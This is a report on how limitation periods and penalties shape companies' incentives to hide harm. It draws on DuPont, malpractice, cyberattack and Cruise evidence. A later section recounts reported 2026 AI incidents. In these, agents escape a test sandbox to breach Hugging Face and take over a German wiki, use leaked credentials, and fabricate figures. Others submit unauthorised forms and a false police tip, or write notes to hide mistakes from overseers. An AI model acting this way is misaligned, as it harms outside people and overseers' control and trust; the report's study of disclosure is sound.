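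Whether the failure to report continues past the deadline is just as unsettled. A developer would stress that SB 53 itself sets a fixed 15-day deadline and has no equivalent of the clause about an adequately informed commission. The developer might add that a late report is less useful to the Office of Emergency Services than to the CPSC, because the Office cannot order a recall.

The Attorney General could answer that the duty to report the coffee pots also had a deadline, of 24 hours, and that the duty to report an AI incident does not end after the fifteenth day. The office can pass reports to other agencies that may be able to act. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, and each summary will be incomplete as long as the developer fails to report.

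California's Supreme Court takes an approach closer to Manion's. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), it let a customer sue over recent copier charges because each new overcharge was a separate wrong, even though he had known about the first ones for too long to sue over them. That reasoning would help the Attorney General against a developer that failed to report a series of incidents, but much less with a single entry in the logs.

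The Attorney General may also be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and has a four-year time limit. Its penalties are much smaller, so it would be a poor substitute.

### New York

New York's general period is longer. Section 214 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules allows three years to sue for a statutory penalty, and the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models, does not appear to replace that limit. The three years normally run from the violation, whether or not the Attorney General knows about it.

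New York's Attorney General has six years to act against repeated or persistent illegality under a separate provision, section 63(12) of the Executive Law. One unreported incident may not count as repeated or persistent. The provision mainly authorizes injunctions and repayment, and even if it applied, it probably would not extend the time limit for seeking the RAISE Act's own penalty.

New York courts extend the limitations period for continuing unlawful acts but not for the continuing effects of an earlier one. A developer would argue that its silence after the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline is an effect of one missed report, while the Attorney General would argue that each day of silence is a further failure to do what the law requires. *Spectrum* supports the Attorney General's argument, but a New York judge would be free to follow *Midwest Generation* instead.

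### The European Union

The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act itself sets no limitation period for these fines and leaves procedural details to implementing rules that the Commission adopts.

Even if those rules set no time limit, the Commission would not have unlimited time. In a 1972 case about a cartel of dye manufacturers, the European Court of Justice held that legal certainty prevented the Commission from delaying a fine indefinitely, although no law then set a deadline. The Council of Ministers responded in 1974 with a regulation that gave the Commission five years for most competition fines. For a continuing infringement, the five years start when the infringement ends.

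The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, uses the same formula. It also restarts the five years whenever the Commission takes a formal step in its investigation, up to a total of ten years. The Act is the most likely model for AI fines. American courts have had to work out for themselves whether a continuing infringement delays the start of the period, but the Act's text makes clear that it does.

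The remaining question is whether failing to report an incident is such an infringement. Providers of the most powerful models must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay. Keeping track is an ongoing activity, and "without undue delay" is closer to the CPSC's "immediately" than to a fixed date. The Commission therefore has a better textual argument than either state's Attorney General.

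### The dates for the invented incident

This example assumes that all three laws cover the altered allergy entries, which is doubtful for SB 53, and that the European fines follow the five-year model. The developer stays silent from 12 April 2027 until the clinic's audit, then reports to everyone on 30 June 2030.

| Law | Report due | Fine expires if the breach ended at the deadline | Fine expires if the breach lasted until the report |
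|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 27 April 2027 | April 2028 | June 2031 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 15 April 2027 | April 2030 | June 2033 |
| EU AI Act | Late April 2027 | April 2032 | June 2035 |

If the breach ended at the reporting deadline, the time limits on both American fines would expire before anyone outside the company knew what had happened, New York's by about two months. An engineer who took the logs to both states' attorneys general in January 2029 would be nine months too late in California, but New York would still have more than a year to sue.

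If the breach lasted until the developer reported the incident, both states could still act, though California would have only a year from the report to investigate and file. A developer that never reported could still be fined in 2040 or later under either state's law.

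## Evidence from other industries on hiding and reporting harm

Lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont have made public a rare record of managers deciding what to do about a harm unknown to outsiders. In 1951 DuPont began using PFOA, a chemical that does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The plant released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and people nearby drank it in their tap water. DuPont did not stop using PFOA until 2013.

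### DuPont's decision in 1984

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct what DuPont knew and what its choices cost. In 1981 DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled the chemical PFOA while pregnant. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains and found PFOA there too.

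That May, the heads of DuPont's business units considered three options:

- Stop using PFOA, which would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk.
- Keep using it, but build an incinerator for $1 million and run it for $1 million a year.
- Keep using it and do nothing about the emissions.

The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to do nothing about the emissions, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

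Shapira and Zingales calculated whether this decision was profitable. In 1984 money, building and running the incinerator would have cost about $19 million. DuPont's eventual legal bill was more than $1.1 billion, but it paid nearly all of that in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8%, the 1984 interest rate on US Treasury bills, those payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. An executive who foresaw the whole bill would still have expected to save the company money by not building the incinerator if the chance of punishment seemed lower than 19%. If DuPont had paid ten years sooner, the bill would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the threshold would have been 7.4%.

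To show the effect of delay, the article also equates $1 billion paid in 2017, 33 years after the meeting, with $100 million in 1984. At a discount rate of 9.8%, a single $1 billion payment in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984. The $100 million figure fits DuPont's actual payments, because more than $470 million came due in 2005. The threshold depends heavily on the high interest rates of 1984. At 4%, the same payments would have been worth about $390 million, and if the incinerator still cost $19 million, the threshold would have been about 5%.

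The executives' own estimate of the chance of punishment is harder to establish. Shapira and Zingales argue that only a series of chance events exposed DuPont. The first family to sue found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies. One of DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people exposed to a toxic substance sue for the cost of medical monitoring. The residents used settlement money to fund a huge health study, which linked PFOA to six diseases. If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

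The 19% figure probably understates the risk of exposure, because it covers only one of the possible routes. 3M, which supplied the PFOA, publicly announced that it would phase the chemical out after one of its employees raised concerns with the regulator. A 19% chance over 33 years is also equivalent to a detection rate of only about 0.6% a year. At the 10% annual rate for price-fixing cartels, the secret would have had less than a 4% chance of lasting 33 years.

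DuPont tried to make the harm from PFOA less likely to be detected. It numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects so it could collect and shred them, and a company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down. When scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An AI developer would be making much the same choice if it stopped investigating its agent's behaviour after the first bad log entry.

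The documents do not show anyone at DuPont making the calculations that Shapira and Zingales made. The memo on the 1984 meeting left out key findings and recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was harmless. After questioning the chief executive under oath, Bilott thought the executive had apparently not known the worst.

The DuPont case is strong evidence that a company can hide harm for decades and that the prospect of paying so much later deters very little. But DuPont did eventually pay, so the case shows the value of delaying liability, not of escaping it through an expired limitation period. An AI developer probably can't count on a 33-year delay, because PFOA caused diseases that take a long time to appear and have many other causes, whereas a clinic can compare its altered records with a backup.

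### DuPont's time-limit defences

DuPont argued that some of the claims were filed too late. Travis Abbott grew up drinking the contaminated water in Ohio and had testicular cancer at 16, in 1994. The cancer appeared in his other testicle in 2015, and he sued in November 2017. Ohio gives people harmed by toxic chemicals two years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, that the exposure caused their injury.

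DuPont argued that the claims were late, citing newspaper coverage, lawsuits by Abbott's relatives and a health questionnaire he had completed in 2006. In the Sixth Circuit's *In re E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (2022), the majority said that Ohio law does not require people to read the news or know about their family's legal affairs. The test was whether Abbott had come across information that should have alerted him, and DuPont had not shown that he had. Counting from the definitive diagnosis, he filed his claim for the second cancer two days before the deadline. The court upheld awards of $40 million to him and $250,000 to his wife. One judge dissented in part and would have let the jury decide whether the claims were late.

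Ohio's discovery rule preserved Abbott's claim for the first cancer. If the two years had run from the injury, the claim would have expired in the 1990s, before the public knew about the PFOA. The ruling also suggests that a regulator's published summary of an AI incident would not start the limitation period in Ohio for a patient who never saw it, at least if nothing else had put her on notice.

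West Virginia residents got past the deadline on a different ground. In *Rhodes et al v. E. I. Du Pont De Nemours and Company* (2009), the federal judge refused to dismiss their claims as late, because DuPont was still releasing PFOA, which might amount to a continuing wrong. The judge rejected most of the claims for other reasons, leaving only the claim for medical monitoring. If an AI agent overwrites records on a single day, that is less likely to count as a continuing wrong, even though the errors stay in the database.

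DuPont kept using the defence. Mealey's *DuPont* (2020) reports that the company told an Ohio court in April 2020 that another cancer victim had known of the link for more than two years before suing.

The time limit may have helped DuPont most against the government. Federal law required DuPont to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about evidence of substantial risk. The EPA learned of the 1981 data on pregnant workers in March 2001, from Bilott, and filed its complaint in July 2004. The agency's head of enforcement explained the eventual settlement in a memo, Nakayama (2005), *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure to Submit Substantial Risk Information*. It sets out how far the penalty for withholding the 1981 data depended on the rulings a judge might make:

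| Possible ruling | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| The violation continued until 2001, and every day counts | $183.8 million |
| The violation continued, but only the five years before the complaint count | $16.6 million |
| The violation was complete in 1981 | Nothing |
| Every day counts, but the silence did not directly disrupt the EPA's work | $6.1 million |

The second ruling, a compromise that did not come up in the coffee pot case, would let the agency sue, but the company would pay nothing for most of its years of silence. In this example, it would remove 91% of the maximum penalty. A developer that had kept quiet for 20 years would owe no more than one that had kept quiet for five.

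Nakayama believed the EPA would have won on the time limit but could not be certain. DuPont settled this and seven other alleged violations for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects. The penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, according to the EPA (2005), but the full $16.5 million equalled only one or two months of the profit that executives had wanted to protect in 1984. Since the memo lists several weaknesses in the EPA's case, it is impossible to tell how much the time limit lowered the settlement.

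### Shorter time limits and medical claims

Medical malpractice provides a more systematic test. After insurance premiums soared in the mid-1970s, many American states shortened the time patients had to sue. *The Effects of Tort Reforms on the Frequency and Severity of Medical Malpractice Claims* (Danzon, 1987) compared insurers' records from 49 states for 1975 to 1984, adjusting for differences such as the amount of surgery performed and the size of the urban population. Cutting the limitation period by one year, from an average of about five, reduced claims by 8% and paid claims by 6% to 7%.

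This supports the premise that a defendant stops paying once the period ends. The fall in paid claims is the stronger evidence because it suggests that the deadline did not exclude only weak cases. Danzon expected a larger effect in product liability if more of those claims are filed long after the injury, and the same would apply to hidden AI incidents.

The estimate is tentative, however. An earlier study by Danzon found that changing limitation periods had little or no effect. The later study may also understate the long-run effect, because courts were still considering challenges to many of the new laws.

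It also does not measure concealment, because a patient who never learned of a mistake filed no claim under either the longer or the shorter limit. *Impact of Legal Reforms on Medical Malpractice Costs*, a review by the US Office of Technology Assessment, covers six studies of this kind. One of the reforms it lists is counting the time limit from the event instead of from its discovery, which should give doctors more reason to stay silent. But the studies looked at the number of claims, the size of payments and the cost of insurance, so they could not detect whether doctors told patients less.

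Some reformers wanted fewer claims. Danzon (1984), in *Tort Reform and the Role of Government in Private Insurance Markets*, argued for shorter final cut-offs because insurers struggle to price claims that may arrive decades later under different liability rules. On this view, people with slow-developing injuries should rely on their own insurance. AI developers could make the same argument, since no one knows what law will apply to them in 2040. The argument is weaker where the developer caused the delay by hiding the incident.

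### Cyberattacks that companies withheld

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines the concealment of cyber-attacks, a closer parallel to AI incidents. Investors usually cannot see that hackers have broken into a company, so managers can often choose whether to tell them. The paper compares attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered.

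Share prices fell by about 0.7% after companies disclosed cyberattacks and by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack came to light. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. They estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

The gap combines the effect of the attack's seriousness with any punishment for the cover-up, and the punishment could be small. If the withheld attacks were worse to begin with, they would have cost more however the news came out. If punishment accounted for the whole gap, the concealment multiplier would be about five. That would exceed every break-even figure in the $100 million example, and managers would have been foolish to keep quiet.

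The study supports the premises that managers expect disclosure to be expensive and that they weigh this against the chance of discovery. If the 40% estimate also holds for AI developers, they will mostly disclose incidents that customers or journalists already suspect, where disclosure adds least. The comparison is imperfect because a hacked company is partly a victim, while a developer has to admit that its own product did the damage. A privately held developer also has no share price to protect, although it may be just as worried about its next funding round.

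In a companion study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders traded on their knowledge of withheld attacks before the news came out. They were less likely to do so where state law clearly required the company to report the attack than where the decision depended on managers' judgement. The finding concerns trading, not whether the company eventually disclosed the attack, but it suggests that managers exploit a secret less when the duty to report is clear.

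Neither study involves a limitation period, and a share price can fall after every claim has expired.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

Disclosing harm may not always cost money in the short term. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began looking for its own medical errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007, about six years on each side of the change.

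New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospital's total liability costs fell by 59%. Healio's *Medical error disclosure policy helped cut claims, costs* (2014) describes a smaller study of the same system's gastroenterology claims, which found 38 claims before the programme and 28 after it.

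These are large reductions, but the study followed one hospital system with no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the study's later years. Kachalia told the Harvard Gazette, in *Early action on medical errors cuts claims costs* (2010), that several factors might explain the decrease. In a passage quoted by HealthLeaders, the researchers concluded only that a hospital can introduce such a programme without increasing its claims and costs. Some patients who accepted an early offer may also have received less than a court would have awarded.

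Most American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. But in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) examined eight years of claims against 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty and found that the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery. The laws made little difference for surgeons.

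One likely explanation is that a patient already knows something went wrong after a bad operation, but may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology. The laws kept the apology from being used as evidence but did not stop the patient from suing over what it revealed. Michigan's programme included an investigation and an offer of money, which gave patients less reason to hire a lawyer.

The clinic with the altered allergy entries is more like the patient with the missed diagnosis. It does not know that it has a claim, so it would probably make one if the developer admitted the error without offering help. An offer to repair the records and warn the patients might still reduce the total cost. But Michigan's figures are a poor guide to how much the developer would save. A hospital usually has a continuing relationship with its patients, whereas the clinic has never heard of the developer.

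### When companies report themselves

To encourage disclosure, the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties in 1991 if they handed over evidence of risk that they should already have reported. According to Shapira and Zingales, the industry sent in 11,000 reports, about four times as many as it had filed in the previous 15 years combined. If all of these were overdue, companies had reported only about a fifth of what the law required over that period.

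The true share could be higher, because some companies probably sent in doubtful studies to be safe. It could also be lower, because companies did not submit everything. DuPont took part in the programme and settled with the EPA under it in 1996, but the agency did not receive the 1981 data on pregnant workers until Bilott sent it five years later. The programme also gave DuPont a new defence. Nakayama concedes in his memo that the EPA's changing statements had left companies unsure what they still had to report, which weakened the agency's case over the contaminated drinking water.

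*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a later EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report violations if the agency had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for special attention. Larger facilities also reported more. Every facility was offered the lower penalty, so the link between reporting and agency scrutiny suggests that companies confess partly because they expect the regulator to find out anyway.

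Both episodes support the premise that companies weigh the consequences of reporting harm against those of staying silent. The amnesty reduced the penalty for reporting, while inspections affected how likely companies thought they were to be caught. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot inspect an AI developer's logs, so a lower penalty for prompt reporting may achieve less with AI developers than it did with factories.

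### Secrets that never come out

Successful concealment leaves no record, and this affects nearly all of the evidence. Amir and colleagues could include a withheld cyberattack only if someone outside the company discovered it. The attacks that nobody found may have been smaller, better hidden or both. The average fall of 3.6% therefore describes the companies that were caught and could be a poor estimate of what the others stood to lose.

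Harms that stay hidden are missing from the evidence, and this problem is worse for a case study. Shapira and Zingales could examine DuPont's files only because the company failed to keep the harm secret. The finding is more surprising because DuPont was a respected company with a reputation to protect, but one case can't show how many other companies faced similar decisions or what they chose. If a company hid a comparable harm until it closed, that harm would not appear in any court file.

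Malpractice data have a similar gap because they count only patients who made a claim. If a shorter limitation period had led doctors to hide more mistakes, that would also have reduced the number of claims. Some of Danzon's 8% drop could therefore be due to extra concealment rather than patients filing too late, but the data cannot separate the two.

Researchers can partly get around this by looking at events that expose old secrets for unrelated reasons. Two examples are the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which led to new scrutiny of its clients, and the EPA's amnesty. They suggest that about a third of frauds and a fifth of required chemical reports come to light in normal times. These are very different kinds of secrets, so the similarity between the rates may be a coincidence, but both rates suggest that studies based only on known cases leave out most cases.

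### Testing the time limit itself

None of these studies isolates the effect of a limitation period on concealment. The laboratory experiment on tax evasion comes closest, but it tested whether people cheat, not whether they report.

A rule in American tax law could provide a better test. The government normally has three years to demand more tax. Since 2004, if a taxpayer fails to report a transaction that the tax authority has listed as an avoidance scheme, the period for that transaction stays open until at least a year after the taxpayer or an adviser supplies the information. The period no longer expires while the taxpayer stays silent, so if the argument is right, reporting should have increased. But the same Act introduced new penalties for failing to report these transactions, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2004 would mix the two effects.

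Hospitals might offer a cleaner comparison. Many keep internal records of errors, and states have changed their malpractice time limits at different times. A researcher with access to those records could measure the share of known errors that hospitals disclosed to patients before and after a state shortened its limit, then compare the change with hospitals in states that kept the same limit. The study would include errors that never led to a claim, which are missing from insurers' data, but it would still miss errors that nobody recorded.

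## What AI developers have disclosed and withheld

Companies, journalists and researchers have published enough dates for several AI incidents to separate how long the developer took to notice each one from how long it then stayed silent.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. AI agents in the test got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August, which gives these dates:

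| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left each other messages on an internal server, and some reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed late in the month |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, which they let continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found signs that someone had taken full control of the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
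| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate agents' activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and the two companies matched their evidence |
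| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after the break-in ended and disclosed it the next day. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not connected its test with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about the passwords, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

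Critics have concentrated on the earlier alerts. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes some could have led to an earlier response. It explains that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were.

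A time limit can hardly have influenced OpenAI here. Hugging Face had already found the break-in, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so it would probably have identified the company soon anyway. It would then have had until about July 2028 to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which sets a two-year limit. The case fits Amir and colleagues' finding that companies mostly disclose cyberattacks that outsiders already suspect.

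### The German wiki

OpenAI did not voluntarily disclose a similar incident from the same spring. Agents working on ordinary web-search tasks had taken over DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and used it to swap answers and advice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there.

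Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, assembled most of the following timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents first wrote to the wiki |
| 16–22 June | Their activity peaked, and the site's administrator fought them over edits |
| 21–22 June | Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared, and the activity died out |
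| 26 August | OpenAI published its Hugging Face report, which did not mention the wiki |
| 31 August | OpenAI replied to a letter from members of Congress without mentioning the wiki |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters published the story |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirmed it |

It is uncertain when OpenAI's managers learned of the incident. The visits in June suggest that somebody at the company had noticed it, but an internet address does not show who visited or whom they told. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) relied on the research and two people familiar with the matter.

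Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial, as Nolan describes it, does not cover the executives. OpenAI also did not say when it had learned of the incident.

OpenAI argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. There is some support for this. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category.

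Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face breach, and that it refused to answer. The lack of an industry-wide definition does not explain the refusal, because OpenAI did not need one to answer. Mowshowitz calls the omission a cover-up.

An earlier statement is harder to judge. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach, "which involved a platform-level compromise". That may well be true, since writing on a dormant wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company's systems. But the statement could also lead readers to think there was little else to report. Whether OpenAI intended that depends on what the people who wrote it knew about the wiki in July.

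OpenAI told at least one regulator about the wiki. Nolan reports that on 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI was in the same position as the developer in the clinic example that informs only the authorities.

Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Outside pressure might have made OpenAI more careful, but its own staff had already seen similar behaviour on its internal server, and the company kept testing.

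If OpenAI knew by 22 June, it kept quiet for 74 days. A time limit on liability is unlikely to have been the motive, because the wiki's administrator was already fighting the agents in June and so knew about the damage at once. The researchers also say the agents identified themselves in their posts as OpenAI's. Any claim over a site with two edits a year would also be small.

The case is also evidence about the detection rate. At the 10% annual rate in the $100 million example, a secret has about a 2% chance of coming out within 74 days. If incidents like this one typically came out after 74 days, the annual detection rate, h, would be about 5, and hiding the incident would cost about $98 million with or without a four-year limit. However, one exposed incident can't establish a typical rate, and these agents left thousands of posts on a public website, where a stranger could find them much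 more easily than the altered allergy entries in a clinic's private database.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI set out how it would track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models pursue aims that it did not intend. It published six reports at the same time. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes them:

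- During training, an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote notes telling itself not to be subservient to people. This happened 27 times.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes from the person overseeing it.
- A model used leaked login details without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county, failed to find them, and made them up.
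- A model uploaded a file to the web so that it could cite the file as a source.
- Agents used an internal server to exchange messages.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded them to public websites to share them.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. But the framework is voluntary, and Forlini notes that OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself.

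Most of these six incidents have no obvious victim who could sue, although the owner of the leaked login details is a possible exception.

The earliest invented citation dates from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI published its report, although OpenAI may not have noticed it straight away. Eleven months is short compared with most limitation periods, but it is nearly all of the one year that California appears to allow for seeking penalties. If a state law had required OpenAI to report that incident, the Attorney General would have had only weeks left to sue by the time the report came out.

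### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic has disclosed some incidents after longer delays, but most of that time passed before it knew about them. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work.

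That search missed some transcripts. In August, staff preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the company notified everyone affected and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The public learned of the January incident about eight months after it happened, but only about a month after Anthropic discovered it.

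In another case, an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported publicly on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. By then the facts had been public for 11 weeks, so the company could not have been waiting for anyone's claim to expire.

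On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described further cases on real websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a form it should not have, and got around access restrictions. Anthropic wrote that these cases were much less severe than the earlier break-ins and had minimal real-world impact. It said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

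More details of two of the cases soon became public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model meant to practise on a copy of a visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications to the State Department's live site in May and August. The department processed none of them.

A model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for nearly all of that time, and it seems to have taken no more than a couple of weeks to tell the police after finding out.

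This difference matters for the law, though it would not have mattered to a detective who spent August following the false lead. A harsher penalty for silence would have led Anthropic to warn the police only slightly earlier. To warn them much earlier, Anthropic would have had to check its records sooner.

The limitation period gave Anthropic no obvious reason to keep quiet about any of these cases. Under a discovery rule, notifying the people affected started the time limit for any claim. Anthropic had another reason to disclose bad news early, because it filed in October to sell shares to the public, and investors who buy shares can sue over facts a company left out.

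### Cruise's missing 20 feet

An earlier case involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise staff who knew about the dragging played video of the crash to regulators but did not mention the dragging. A written report to the federal road safety agency also omitted it |
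| 24 October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled its cars' software, and its chief executive resigned |
| June 2024 | California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay the road safety agency $1.5 million over its incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine |
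| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the taxi business |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had intended to let officials see the dragging in the video without describing it to them, and that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of the video. The firm blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that staff had meant to deceive them.

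It also found that Cruise's managers had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. Concern for reputation therefore explains the omission better than a time limit does. The victim knew that a driverless car had hit her, and she had two years to sue under California law. Even if nobody had told her about the dragging, her lawyers could have demanded the video.

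The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, since it could no longer run driverless taxis in the state. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) reports that the recall covered all 950 of Cruise's vehicles. It is hard to tell how much of this Cruise would have suffered for the crash alone, but a regulator that can suspend a licence can impose a large concealment multiplier without waiting for a lawsuit.

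### Launches, politics and lawsuits

No public account of these cases shows anyone discussing when a claim would expire. The incidents came out quickly, but that does not show whether time limits influenced the decision to conceal them, because a manager could plan to keep a secret for years and fail after ten weeks. The evidence for other motives is better, though all of it is circumstantial.

OpenAI was launching Astra when news broke that other OpenAI agents had been coordinating on a public wiki. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own tests had shown that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. News of the agents' coordination would have been unwelcome at that moment.

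OpenAI also had political reasons for silence. Members of Congress were questioning it, and one promised hearings if his party won the House in November. Five days after the wiki story appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The call may be sincere, but a general duty to report could also suit OpenAI better than being the only company to disclose, because its competitors would have to disclose their embarrassing incidents too.

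Developers may withhold information because they fear lawsuits, even if they give no thought to time limits. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited an outside review to the events of 7 to 13 July. That decision may reflect such caution, although most of the key events occurred on those days.

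A product launch or an election is over within months, so a developer that stays silent because of one gains most from its silence in the first weeks. A four-year limit on liability would add little to that gain.

### What companies tell their investors

These cases come from three companies. Allmendinger and colleagues looked more broadly, comparing AI incidents with the risks that companies describe to investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important.

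The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and people checked samples of the results. The researchers could then check, for 1,901 incidents, whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

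| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

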